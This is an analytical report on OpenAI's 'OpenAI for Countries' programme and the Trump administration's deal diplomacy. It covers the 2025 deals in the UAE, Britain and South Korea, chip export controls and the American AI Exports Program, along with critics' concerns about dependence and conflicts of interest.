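# OpenAI for Countries and the Trump administration's deal diplomacy

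## OpenAI for Countries and three presidential trips in 2025

OpenAI for Countries is a programme through which OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, offers national governments help with data centres, access to its models and training. The company launched it on 7 May 2025 and promised to run it "in coordination with the US government". Within five months OpenAI had announced projects in the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and South Korea. President Donald Trump visited all three countries that year, and on each visit the White House presented company investments and sales as results of his meetings, a practice known as deal diplomacy.

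The closeness of the dates raises two separate questions. The first is whether the diplomacy produced the deals or only determined when companies announced them. The second is whether the deals delivered what the parties promised. Answering either requires first establishing who signed what, when, and with what legal force.

### What OpenAI offered governments

The programme grew out of Stargate, the data-centre project that OpenAI announced with Trump, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank in January 2025. Stargate's first site is in Abilene, Texas, and its partners said they planned to spend $500 billion over four years. When it launched the new programme, OpenAI (2025) said that many countries had asked for their own Stargates. *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (Axios, 2025) reported that the company had heard this request often at the AI Action Summit in Paris earlier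 that year.

A partner country would get a data centre on its own soil, which OpenAI presented as a way for the country to keep control of its data. Its citizens would get a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture and aimed at health care, education and public services. OpenAI and local funders would both put money into a start-up fund, and OpenAI promised to keep improving the security of its models and the buildings that house them.

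Under the last item, partner countries would invest in Stargate. At the launch OpenAI wrote of expanding "the global Stargate Project". Ten days later it added a link to a security note, in which it described commitments from partner nations to expand Stargate "here in the U.S." Axios also reported that participants would help fund the infrastructure in their own countries, so a government that joined could expect to pay towards data centres both there and in America. OpenAI published no prices. It set a first goal of ten projects with countries or regions.

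OpenAI called all this "democratic AI". The company's examples were people's freedom to choose how they direct AI, limits on governments that would use AI to amass control, and free competition. (The first partner turned out to be the UAE, a federation of hereditary monarchies.)

### Why Washington had a say

A data centre for advanced AI needs many thousands of specialised chips, most of them designed by Nvidia, and the US government decides which countries may have them. To sell to restricted destinations, the seller needs an export licence from the Commerce Department. *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) reports that the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022 and extended the rules a year later to other countries, including the UAE, for fear that China would get the chips through intermediaries.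 OpenAI could therefore promise a data centre in Abu Dhabi only if Washington allowed the chips to be exported there, and the company said in its security note that it was already "proactively engaging" with export control officials.

Trump began his Gulf tour in Saudi Arabia on 13 May. That same day, his administration announced that it would rescind the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, as the law firm Steptoe recounts in *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. The rule would have required licences worldwide for certain advanced chips and, for the first time, controlled the export of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model). Companies would have had to comply from 15 May. Rescinding it meant that Trump could negotiate access to chips in person. Another law firm, O'Melveny, expected the administration to bargain country by country instead,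 weighing trade and foreign policy alongside security.

The American government's power to grant or refuse licences mattered much more in the Gulf than in the later British and Korean cases. OpenAI's announcements for Britain and Korea mention neither a licence nor American approval.

### Abu Dhabi, May 2025

Work on the Gulf deals began before the trip. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, controls G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. He went to Washington in March 2025, partly to press for easier access to Nvidia chips, and the UAE pledged during his visit to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, spent several days in the UAE shortly before Trump arrived. OpenAI was also in talks by then, and Hawkins and colleagues reported on 13 May that it might announce data-centre capacity in the UAE within days, though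 their sources called the discussions fluid.

On 15 May, at the Qasr Al Watan palace in Abu Dhabi, Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, attended the unveiling of a 5-gigawatt AI campus. (One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) G42 would build the ten-square-mile campus, starting with 1 gigawatt, and operate it with American companies. The computing power was for large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

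The ceremony was based on an agreement between the two governments, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. Its public description, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, is four paragraphs long. Under the framework, the United States would "facilitate" cooperation, including the first gigawatt of the campus, and the two governments would make Emirati investment in America easier. A working group was to follow within 30 days. The description gives no sums of money or number of chips, and it doesn't specify whether the framework is binding.

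A White House fact sheet released the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), contained firmer terms. In it, the White House reported that the UAE had committed to "invest in, build, or finance" data centres in the United States at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. The UAE would also bring its security regulations closer to America's to stop chips from being diverted to third countries. The fact sheet names Boeing, ExxonMobil, Qualcomm and Amazon Web Services, but not OpenAI.

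The number of chips the UAE may import is less certain than much of the coverage suggests. Hawkins and colleagues described a draft, still under negotiation, that allowed 500,000 top-end chips a year until 2027. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building in the UAE, possibly including OpenAI. Two days later, a Reuters dispatch in the Malay Mail (2025) gave the same yearly figure and G42 share, but called the agreement preliminary and gave 2030 as a possible end date. The total would be about 1.5 million chips over three years or 3 million over six. By contrast, the research firm SemiAnalysis called the quota "guaranteed" in *AI Arrives in the Middle East*.

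The Hawkins article also gives a figure of 1 million to 1.5 million for G42 alone, but this measures computing power in equivalents of one Nvidia chip, the H100. G42's fifth over three years would be about 300,000 chips, which is consistent with that figure if each chip does the work of three to five H100s.

Neither the Commerce Department's description nor the White House fact sheet contains a quota, so the 500,000 figure is best treated as a ceiling that negotiators discussed. Actual approvals have been smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors for G42, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025).

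On 22 May, a week after the ceremony, OpenAI announced Stargate UAE together with G42, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and the network-equipment maker Cisco. The project is a 1-gigawatt cluster inside the new campus, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. According to the joint release, SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), G42 will build the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, Nvidia will supply GB300 systems, and Cisco will provide security and connectivity. The photograph in the release shows the UAE's president and Sheikh Tahnoon with executives of the six companies, and the caption lists no American official.

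OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* described an agreement "developed in close coordination with the U.S. government" and thanked Trump "for his support in making it possible". Axios reported in *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025) that the US government, which has a say through its export controls, had approved the effort. The chips still needed separate export licences, which came later. The first of these left out G42, according to Tom's Hardware in *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*.

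Neither company text gives a cost for Stargate UAE. Axios, citing one source, reported that the total could be $20 billion, with $8 billion to $10 billion going to the Gulf and the same amount to the United States. The UAE would match each dollar invested in the Abu Dhabi campus with a dollar for American AI infrastructure, including Stargate. The promise in the White House fact sheet is different because it concerns the size and power of data centres, and equal spending would buy equal capacity only if building costs were the same in both places.

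Accounts of the ChatGPT part also differ. Axios reported that the UAE would get subscriptions to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, for its entire population. OpenAI promised only that the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide", which could mean much less.

The Emirati government treated the company project and the state agreement as one thing. On 28 May, the UAE's ambassador in Washington called the campus the "first mover" under the partnership and described it as a collaboration between G42, OpenAI and the other four companies (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*).

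### Britain, September 2025

In July 2025 OpenAI and the British government signed a memorandum of understanding on AI infrastructure and the wider use of AI. Such memorandums set out plans and are usually not binding. Stargate UK followed on 16 September, the day Trump arrived in Britain for his second state visit, accompanied by American technology executives. OpenAI's partners in the project were Nvidia and Nscale, a British data-centre company, and one of the likely sites was Cobalt Park in north-east England.

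The selling point was sovereign AI, meaning a country's ability to run AI on its own soil and under its own law. OpenAI's models would run on British hardware for work where jurisdiction matters, such as public services, finance and national security. But OpenAI committed to little. In *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025), it said it would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 AI chips in the first quarter of 2026, meaning it would look into buying the use of them, with the "potential" to reach 31,000 over time. Press reports presented this as a firm plan. Nolan (2025) wrote in *Big Tech companies pledge $42 billion in U.K. investments* that the project "will start with 8,000 GPUs in 2026, scaling to 31,000".

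The British government counted OpenAI among the American companies that together pledged £31 billion during the visit. OpenAI's share of that money is hard to find. The release, the UK Government's *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery*, attaches sums to seven companies:

- Microsoft, £22 billion
- Google, £5 billion
- CoreWeave, £1.5 billion
- Salesforce, £1.4 billion
- AI Pathfinder, just over £1 billion
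- BlackRock, £500 million
- Scale AI, £39 million

These already add up to about £31.4 billion, none of it from OpenAI. OpenAI's contribution was possible demand for chips that others would buy and install. Its 8,000 chips would be one-fifteenth of the 120,000 that Nvidia and its partners planned to deploy in Britain.

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, the US and UK governments signed their own document, the Technology Prosperity Deal, which covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing (*President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom*, 2025). On AI, they intend to run joint research programmes, link their official AI testing institutes and work together on infrastructure. They also intend to promote exports of "the full stack of chips, data centers, and models", an aim the US Commerce Department also pursues through a scheme to promote packages of American AI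 abroad.

The *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, signed at Chequers on 18 September and published by the White House, creates no legally binding obligations, commits neither government to spend anything and mentions no company. It takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement, the Economic Prosperity Deal, and either side may withdraw by written notice. In January 2026, a British minister confirmed that the memorandum is a "political and policy-level understanding", in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026).

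Stargate UK therefore gained nothing legally from the deal. Even so, on 16 September, two days before the signing, the UK Government described the pact as "already bearing fruit" and pointed to the company pledges.

### South Korea, October 2025

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, visited Seoul on 1 October, four weeks before President Trump came to South Korea. *OpenAI's Sam Altman Holds Consecutive Meetings with Chey Tae-won and Lee Jae-yong*, in The Asia Business Daily, gave his schedule as lunch with the chairman of SK Group, a visit to the chairman of Samsung Electronics, and an afternoon meeting with President Lee Jae-myung and both chairmen. At that meeting, President Lee referred to a letter of intent on memory chips that the three companies had already signed, according to the same newspaper's *President Lee Meets Sam Altman*. OpenAI published the whole package afterwards.

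Korea was primarily a supplier. AI systems need large amounts of fast memory, and Samsung and SK hynix are leading makers of it. OpenAI (2025) announced that the two companies planned to raise production, with a target of 900,000 wafer starts a month (a wafer is the silicon disc from which manufacturers cut chips). The rest of the announcement described possible data centres in Korea in cautious terms. Under a memorandum with the Ministry of Science and ICT, OpenAI would "evaluate opportunities" outside the Seoul area. SK Telecom and OpenAI would "explore" one site, and three other Samsung companies would "assess" further capacity. The announcement presents the plans only as part of Stargate, gives no sum of money, and does not mention the US government or OpenAI for Countries.

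An earlier summit may link OpenAI's plans in South Korea to Washington. Lee and Trump met at the White House on 25 August, and business leaders from both countries then gathered at a Washington hotel. The Asia Business Daily called 1 October the first meeting between Altman and the two chairmen since that gathering, which implies that Altman was there. Two reports from August do not confirm this. The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Meets Korea-U.S. Business Leaders* and Financial News' *Lee Jae-yong and Jensen Huang 'Warm Embrace'* (2025) both name Nvidia's chief executive and several other Americans but not Altman, although neither lists all 21 American guests. If Altman did attend, the event may have helped advance the three men's discussions. There is no sign that either government put OpenAI's plans on the agenda, and the company had already formed a partnership with the Korean internet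 company Kakao in February, before the programme existed.

Trump's state visit ended on 29 October with another list of deals. *President Donald J. Trump Brings Home More Billion Dollar Deals* (White House, 2025) claims aircraft orders, gas contracts and shipyard investments. Its technology section includes $5 billion from Amazon for Korean cloud infrastructure. The list does not mention OpenAI or the memory-chip agreements. It includes Samsung Heavy Industries, one of the companies that had signed with OpenAI on 1 October, but only for ship repair and construction.

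Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, and Bae Kyung-hoon, Korea's science minister, signed the Korean Technology Prosperity Deal the same day. According to the White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025), the two countries will coordinate AI exports, cooperate on standards and research security, and lighten regulatory burdens on technology companies, especially on data hosting. McKenzie's *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea* (2025) notes that the agreement is not legally binding and commits no funding. A former White House official told McKenzie that tangible results could take years.

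In remarks carried by Financial News, in *Republic of Korea and United States to Strengthen Cooperation in Emerging Technologies* (2025), Bae connected the new memorandum to OpenAI, saying he expected it to bring more exchange and investment, "following previous MOUs with BlackRock and OpenAI". The minister described the OpenAI agreement as coming before the government's, but did not say that one caused the other.

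During Trump's stop in Japan just before, Kratsios signed a similar deal with the Japanese minister Kimi Onoda. The White House account of the deal does not mention OpenAI.

### The dates compared

| Country | OpenAI's announcement (2025) | Presidential event | Days between | Was the US government a party? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 22 May: Stargate UAE | 15 May: Trump attends the campus unveiling | OpenAI 7 days later | Not to the company agreement, but it approved the project and agreed the framework behind it |
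| UK | 16 September: Stargate UK | 16 September: Trump arrives; 18 September: Technology Prosperity Deal | Same day as the arrival; 2 days before the signing | No, only to the Technology Prosperity Deal |
| South Korea | 1 October: agreements with Samsung, SK and the science ministry | 29 October: state visit and Technology Prosperity Deal | OpenAI 28 days earlier | No, only to the Technology Prosperity Deal |

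## The case that the deals serve the United States and its partners

OpenAI and the Trump administration both argue for working together abroad. When it launched OpenAI for Countries, the company called partnering closely with the US government "the best way to advance democratic AI". Supporters argue that foreign governments will buy advanced AI from someone, and that China loses the market if they build on American chips and models. Selling the most advanced chips to many countries requires American approval, so the US government also has a say over who uses them. The partners' money also helps to pay for data centres in the United States.

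### Democratic rails and the Chinese alternative

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, has made the first part of this case most often. On the day of the launch, he told Axios that the world would have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI, and that there was a "window" to get much of the world building on democratic AI. In Brunswick Review's *A Race for the World*, he said that there are only two options because only the United States and China can build AI at scale, and that this makes the competition "a zero-sum game".

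Lehane calls the American option "democratic rails", a term that appears in Fox Business' *Trump enlists OpenAI to help launch first installment of Stargate Project*. The image comes from finance. OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025), a paper addressed to Europe, credits the United States and Europe with building the world's "financial rails" and spreading democratic values in the process. OpenAI wants the two to do the same with AI before China, which aims to lead the field by 2030. Sam Altman put the commercial aim more plainly when he told US senators that "we want the whole world on the US stack", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell Democratic AI*. The stack runs from chips up to applications such as ChatGPT.

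Officials make much the same argument but talk less about democracy. The reasoning, according to TubeGraph's summary of an episode of *All-In*, the podcast that David Sacks co-hosts, is that the country with the largest ecosystem wins because its technology becomes the standard that others build on. By March 2026 Sacks was saying this had already happened. *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'* (Combs, 2026) reports that he called the decision to sell chips to the UAE a turning point and rejected the claim that selling a chip there amounted to selling it to China. In a statement from the Commerce Department's International Trade Administration, William Kimmitt, the under secretary for international trade, said he wants the next generation of AI infrastructure "built on American technology, standards, and values".

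How much China loses is uncertain. SemiAnalysis expected the Gulf deals to lock in the Middle East as a customer before China could win it. But Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy saw little expectation after Trump's 2025 tour that the Gulf states would cut their trade and investment ties with China. In its view, they have enough capital and energy that Washington and Beijing will both need close ties with them. When a data centre is filled with Nvidia chips, a Chinese supplier loses that sale, but the buyer can still deal with China on the next project. Lehane's zero-sum picture would require the first deal to rule that out.

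### A say over who uses the chips

Selling chips abroad carries two security risks. Someone may smuggle the chips to China, or a Chinese company may rent their computing power over the internet. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, addressed both risks four days after the Abu Dhabi ceremony. According to the summary in TBPN Digest's *Sriram Krishnan (White House AI Adviser) breaks down the US-UAE AI acceleration* (2025), American companies must operate and maintain the chips, inspectors can verify that the hardware is still there, and remote-access controls block users in countries of concern. The *All-In* episode put the American-run share at 80 per cent or more.

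A later deal with Qatar follows the same approach. The U.S. Department of Commerce will authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to its *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for American-operated data centres there. The operators must control physical and remote access and identify their customers, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance. If Qatar takes its full allocation, QAI will get a third of the chips, compared with the fifth that negotiators had discussed for G42.

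Washington can also set such conditions without making a deal with anyone. In November 2026 the bureau issued a rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), that restricts chip exports to foreign data centres if they supply large amounts of computing power remotely to companies based in China or other countries of concern. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies with American headquarters that meet reporting requirements. (The rule formally rescinded Biden's AI Diffusion Rule as well, eighteen months after the administration had announced that it would.)

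The argument about control is therefore a good one for export licensing but a weaker one for deal diplomacy, since the bureau can write rules for Malaysia or Brazil without a summit. A partnership adds an American operator on the site, which American authorities can reach more easily than a foreign one.

### Money for data centres in America

Critics of the Gulf deals, especially Democrats, asked why American companies should build in Abu Dhabi rather than in Ohio or Pennsylvania. Metacast's podcast *The Big Gulf AI Deal That's Divided the White House* gives the supporters' answer, that the UAE must invest at home and in America at the same time. Supporters described the ratio between the two investments as dollar for dollar in the *All-In* episode and as megawatt for megawatt in Krishnan's interview. OpenAI gave no ratio and wrote only of "dual investments" in the Abu Dhabi cluster and in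 Stargate sites in the United States.

SemiAnalysis gives a reason to think that Gulf money could pay for data centres that the large American cloud companies would otherwise have postponed or never built. Gulf investors can raise capital more cheaply than those companies, whose finance chiefs limit speculative spending even when demand for computing power is very high.

However, the Center on Global Energy Policy points out that the investment pledges are not binding and that some cover projects already under way. The UAE pledged $1.4 trillion in March 2025, about forty times the center's figure of roughly $35 billion for the UAE's foreign direct investment in the United States in 2023.

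### Why the partners joined

AI gives the UAE a way to use its energy and capital. The Center on Global Energy Policy estimates that the full 5-gigawatt campus would need about a billion cubic feet of gas a day, a tenth of what the state-controlled supplier ADNOC Gas delivers. It considers the country's ability to build power plants quickly a key advantage. OpenAI suggested that Stargate UAE could serve users within 2,000 miles, an area with up to half the world's population. The UAE also has a security motive. In a speech about the need to harden data centres and energy facilities in "a dangerous neighborhood", Ambassador Al Otaiba promised deeper ties to American companies and more investment in American technology.

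These qualities also explain why the Gulf came first. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, lists geopolitical urgency, state investment funds, centralised government and the Gulf states' commercial appeal to American firms.

South Korea had industrial reasons for its deals. OpenAI said its agreements there would support the country's ambition to become one of the top three AI nations. Samsung and SK hynix would gain a very large customer for memory chips, and data centres outside the Seoul area would spread jobs and growth across the country. The British government stressed the investment that American companies had pledged.

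A government can join for any of these reasons without sharing Washington's view of China. That makes the partnerships easier to sign, but it also makes a signature poor evidence that a country has sided with the United States over China.

### From summit deals to a standing scheme

In the Gulf, American officials had negotiated country by country around a presidential trip. Trump's Executive Order 14320, of 23 July 2025, began to make this routine by giving the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a programme for exporting "full-stack" AI packages. The department launched the American AI Exports Program on 21 October, the last day allowed, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*. The administration later replaced "AI" in the name with "SI", for "super intelligence".

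The next stage took longer, and Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) describes delays and some confusion in the rollout. From 1 April to 30 June 2026, companies could apply in consortia, each offering hardware, data systems, models, security and applications as one package. The Commerce Department received 78 applications. Officials said this exceeded expectations, while former Commerce officials had expected far more, as GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) notes.

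On 16 November 2026 the department named the first 33 consortia. According to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, American commercial diplomats will offer their packages to foreign governments and customers from a "menu". Selected packages get three kinds of help:

- **Diplomacy:** priority in talks between governments. IAPS's *Promoting the Stack* suggests that the State Department could use such talks to clear obstacles like data-privacy rules or limits on foreign investment.
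- **Licensing:** faster export control reviews.
- **Finance:** priority referrals to federal lenders. The main one is the Export-Import Bank, which has more than $100 billion of unused lending capacity, according to The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports*.

The Export-Import Bank (EXIM) has relaxed its terms for these exports. It promises to replace some of its procedures with simpler statements from exporters. It will also count more foreign-made content when it decides how much to finance. In a comparison EXIM published, this raises its support by more than $80 million, or roughly a third.

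The Commerce Department said in an April 2026 notice, summarised in EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia* (2026), that officials may provide this help when they judge that it serves American interests. Selection guarantees neither financing nor any other benefit, and a faster licence review can still end in a refusal.

### Chile: a partnership without a presidential trip

On 17 November 2026, the day after the department named the consortia, OpenAI announced OpenAI for Chile. Chile's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, signed the memorandum of understanding at a conference in California organised by the news company Semafor. Trump did not visit Chile for the deal. The American AI Exports Program backs the agreement, and OpenAI is one of the programme's anchor partners (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*).

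The memorandum is modest and non-binding, and it contains no commitment to invest or buy anything. OpenAI and the ministry will explore using AI in the ministry's paperwork and will train civil servants to use it safely. Chilean start-ups may get technical advice and mentoring. A joint team will set goals and draw up a first work plan. Chile already had its own AI plan, with 177 actions across 14 ministries.

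The Chilean memorandum shows that OpenAI can sign up a government without a presidential visit, as it had in Malta in May 2026, when the government agreed to give citizens free ChatGPT Plus. Neither case is strong evidence about large infrastructure deals. The memorandum covers training and advice, and nothing in it requires a shipment of Nvidia chips. Abu Dhabi needed American approval for its chips, and diplomacy could deliver that approval.

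### Would the companies have made these sales anyway?

Export promotion is worthwhile only if it changes what companies sell or to whom. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, think the program's logic is sound but warn that it could become a way of approving deals that industry would have pursued anyway. They object that the administration has named no target countries and that its selection criteria are vague. Without a list of places where American companies are losing to Chinese ones, officials can count any sale as a success.

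Consensus Drift's *An AI Exports Program Without a Map* predicts that companies will drift towards easy markets, and that officials and well-connected executives will favour deals they want for other reasons. One of the first selections fits that first concern. Salesforce, which leads one of the 33 consortia, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Washington's help may bring it new customers, but it was not shut out of the market before.

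In *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*, Leicht accepts that many countries would buy American technology anyway, but thinks they often buy the wrong things. Some governments want to train their own frontier models on 100,000 Nvidia chips, and others want to run all their AI at home despite record electricity prices. Such projects do little for the buyer or the United States. American officials could steer these governments towards data centres that American companies build and run, with American models on them. The scheme would improve sales that would have happened in some form anyway.

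IFP's *America's AI Exports Program* supports this by arguing that American-operated cloud services are faster to set up and more secure than hardware shipments, and bring in recurring revenue. It recommends that the administration include them explicitly and ideally put them first. The objection also has less force where the law requires an export licence, because no company could have completed those sales alone.

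Leicht's reply holds only if officials shape the deals, and a recent change to the scheme gives them less opportunity. Since 30 November 2026, companies have been able to apply for help with single deals without offering a full package. This may suit smaller buyers who need only one layer of the stack. It also lets a company seek help with a sale it has already negotiated, the case that worries Winter-Levy and Tawil most. To answer them, the Commerce Department would have to show what each buyer had planned before American officials became involved, and whether a Chinese supplier was competing for the contract.

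## The case that the deals create dependence and favour private interests

Critics doubt that American companies, the American government and the partner countries want much the same things, as supporters of the deals assume. Some in Britain worry about relying on American suppliers for national infrastructure. In Washington, critics say that the UAE gave too little in return for its chips, and that its national security adviser had invested in the president's family business while seeking the chips.

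### How sovereign is sovereign AI?

The week after Trump's state visit to Britain, Pia Hüsch and Sophie Williams-Dunning of RUSI, a London defence and security think tank, asked how sovereign infrastructure can be if American companies fund, design, build and operate it. In *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?*, they warn that the investment could weaken Britain's power to regulate. The same companies had lobbied against the Online Safety Act, and Trump had suggested tariffs on countries that tax American digital services. Britain has such a tax, which is forecast to raise £4.4 billion to £5.2 billion over the life of the current government. Ministers who need American money for their AI plans have a reason to give way on regulation and tax, even if nobody asks them to.

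Hüsch and Williams-Dunning complained that nobody had explained what the companies got in return, but they did not show that Britain had given way. The US government did later suspend the Technology Prosperity Deal during a trade dispute, although this held back cooperation between the governments rather than chips or models.

Washington can also cut off access to the models themselves. When OpenAI launched its programme, Sherwood News' *OpenAI's plan for "democratic AI"* (2025) called it "problematic" that the American government would in effect approve another country's sovereign AI. In June 2026, the Trump administration cited national security in ordering Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models anywhere in the world. Sherwood News reported that Anthropic then switched both models off for everyone.

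Running OpenAI's models on British hardware under British law, as the company has offered, would not protect British users from an order like that. The order applied to people by nationality, so a company that obeyed it would have to block British users wherever the chips were. Anthropic was already suing the government over a Pentagon blacklisting, and OpenAI, which has worked closely with the administration abroad, may face less risk. If so, a partner country's access depends partly on its supplier's relations with the White House. RUSI's analysts similarly described American chief executives' ties to Trump's movement as close but "potentially volatile".

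Hüsch and Williams-Dunning largely accept the usual reply that Britain has no better option. British investors do not provide enough capital to build at this scale, and they rule out Chinese money. They count the added computing power as a success, but they want a public discussion of the terms, other trusted sources of capital, and the danger of relying on a single supplier.

Other governments have tried to keep alternatives open. France and the Netherlands stepped up efforts to reduce dependence on American infrastructure in early 2025, and the European Union planned 13 publicly backed "AI Factories". South Korea's government worked with Naver, the country's leading search company, on AI systems built around Naver's Korean-language model. Korea also has bargaining power because OpenAI needs memory chips from Samsung and SK hynix. Britain sells OpenAI nothing comparable, so the argument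 about dependence is stronger there. For now, though, that argument applies much more to Microsoft and Nvidia than to OpenAI, which had promised only to explore using 8,000 chips.

### "Democratic AI" in an unelected state

Sherwood News also questioned OpenAI's talk of "democratic rails" at a time when American companies were signing deals with Saudi Arabia and the UAE, both monarchies with a history of human rights violations. OpenAI did not respond to Sherwood's request for comment.

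The objection is hardest to answer under OpenAI's own definition, which includes limits on governments using AI to amass control. Operatives working for the UAE spied on human rights activists and hacked the baby monitor of one, Ahmed Mansoor. The case became public in 2019, and The New York Times recalled it in a September 2025 investigation of the Gulf deals, republished in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Staff of The New York Times*. Peng Xiao, chief executive of G42, the company building Stargate UAE, used to run a social media app that American intelligence agencies identified as an Emirati spying tool, according to *American National Security for Sale*, a report by the Senate Banking Committee's opposition Democrats.

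In its security note, OpenAI offers "democratic AI rails" to countries that would prefer them to authoritarian versions of AI. "Democratic" here appears to describe where the technology comes from and who sets its rules, and has little to do with how the customer governs. When OpenAI announced the Abu Dhabi project, Chris Lehane told Axios that he wanted to lead countries "onto the U.S. rails", which is a more accurate name for what the UAE joined. Sam Altman defended the project on different grounds, saying that it would let breakthroughs in medicine, education and energy come from more places.

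Both answers are reasonable, but neither covers domestic surveillance. To address it, OpenAI would have to say which uses of its models by the Emirati state it would refuse and how it would detect them.

### Chips, know-how and China

American officials had doubts about the UAE before the Trump deals. The Emirati armed forces had held joint exercises with China's, and G42 had wide-ranging partnerships with Chinese technology companies. Alan Estevez, an under secretary of commerce under Biden, told The New York Times he had warned Sheikh Tahnoon that the sheikh could not share technology with both the United States and China: "You're going to ..." The Biden administration eventually approved a deal with Microsoft that gave G42 a small number of advanced chips under strict conditions, and G42 agreed to remove certain Chinese technology from its operations.

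Trump's officials disagreed about how freely to export advanced chips. David Feith, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, wanted to restrict foreign access to the most advanced chips for at least a year. In early April 2025, Trump dismissed him and five other council officials after a half-hour meeting with the activist Laura Loomer. Loomer said her opposition to Feith had nothing to do with the chip talks. David Sacks then became a key figure in the negotiations. He argued that, with appropriate safeguards, chip sales to the Middle East should be effectively unlimited, because the Gulf's money would otherwise finance Chinese AI.

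In early May a new proposal raised the number of chips from about 100,000 a year to 500,000. Several senior officials tried to block or toughen it. They wanted the UAE to guarantee in advance that it would cancel its military exercises with China or stop sharing technology with Chinese companies. Sacks answered that more demands could make the deal fail and that later talks would settle the security guarantees. Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy, told colleagues that it was vital to finish before the president's trip, according to two people familiar with the matter. If they are right, the trip gave the American side a deadline and a reason to put off its hardest demands.

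The administration's announced safeguards address chip smuggling and rented computing power, but they do much less to prevent transfers of know-how. Senate Banking Democrats cite a Financial Times report that, according to American intelligence under Biden, G42 had supplied technology that China used to improve its missiles. Counting the chips in a data centre would not prevent such a transfer. The Democrats also cite reporting that G42 moved its Chinese holdings to a new investment firm, which they see as a way of hiding G42's ties to Beijing.

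G42 says it is committed to auditing and to working with the Americans to keep their technology out of the wrong hands. In February 2026 it announced a framework for protecting advanced American chips, as part of Pax Silica, a State Department effort to secure the AI supply chain. The Senate Democrats object that this puts G42 in a position to shape standards for its own future purchases.

Still, Washington kept its leverage in Abu Dhabi through export licences. The 35,000 chips it approved for G42 in November 2025 were about a third of the 100,000 a year that the May proposal had set aside for the company. None of the critics cited here documents chips from the new campus reaching China. They argue that chips could do so, and that the United States asked for little in return for taking that risk.

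### Emirati money in World Liberty Financial

Some critics think Washington asked for so little because the Trump and Witkoff families had business ties to Sheikh Tahnoon. In autumn 2024 Trump, Witkoff and their sons launched World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company. On 16 January 2025, four days before Trump took office, a company backed by the sheikh signed a contract to buy 49 per cent of it for $500 million. The Wall Street Journal revealed the purchase a year later, and World Liberty confirmed it to Fortune, according to *How a 'spy sheikh' bought 49% of the Trump family's flagship crypto* (Weiss, 2026). The two men who signed for the sheikh also held top positions at G42.

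The second transaction was public from the start. MGX, an investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, put $2 billion into the crypto exchange Binance and paid with World Liberty's stablecoin, USD1, a digital token with a fixed price of one dollar. World Liberty takes in a dollar for each token, invests the money and keeps the return, so it in effect received a $2 billion deposit. At a yield of 4 per cent, that would bring in $80 million a year, of which about $30 million would go to the Trump family, according to a Bloomberg estimate that the Senate Democrats quote.

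Both transactions overlapped with the UAE's campaign for chips:

| Date (2025) | World Liberty Financial | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January | Sheikh Tahnoon's side signs for the 49 per cent stake | The Biden administration's limits still apply |
| March | The company announces USD1 | Sheikh Tahnoon dines with Trump in Washington and seeks more chips |
| Early May | Witkoff's son Zach announces that MGX will use USD1 for its $2 billion investment | A new proposal raises the yearly number to 500,000 |
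| 15 May | – | Trump and the UAE's president unveil the campus |

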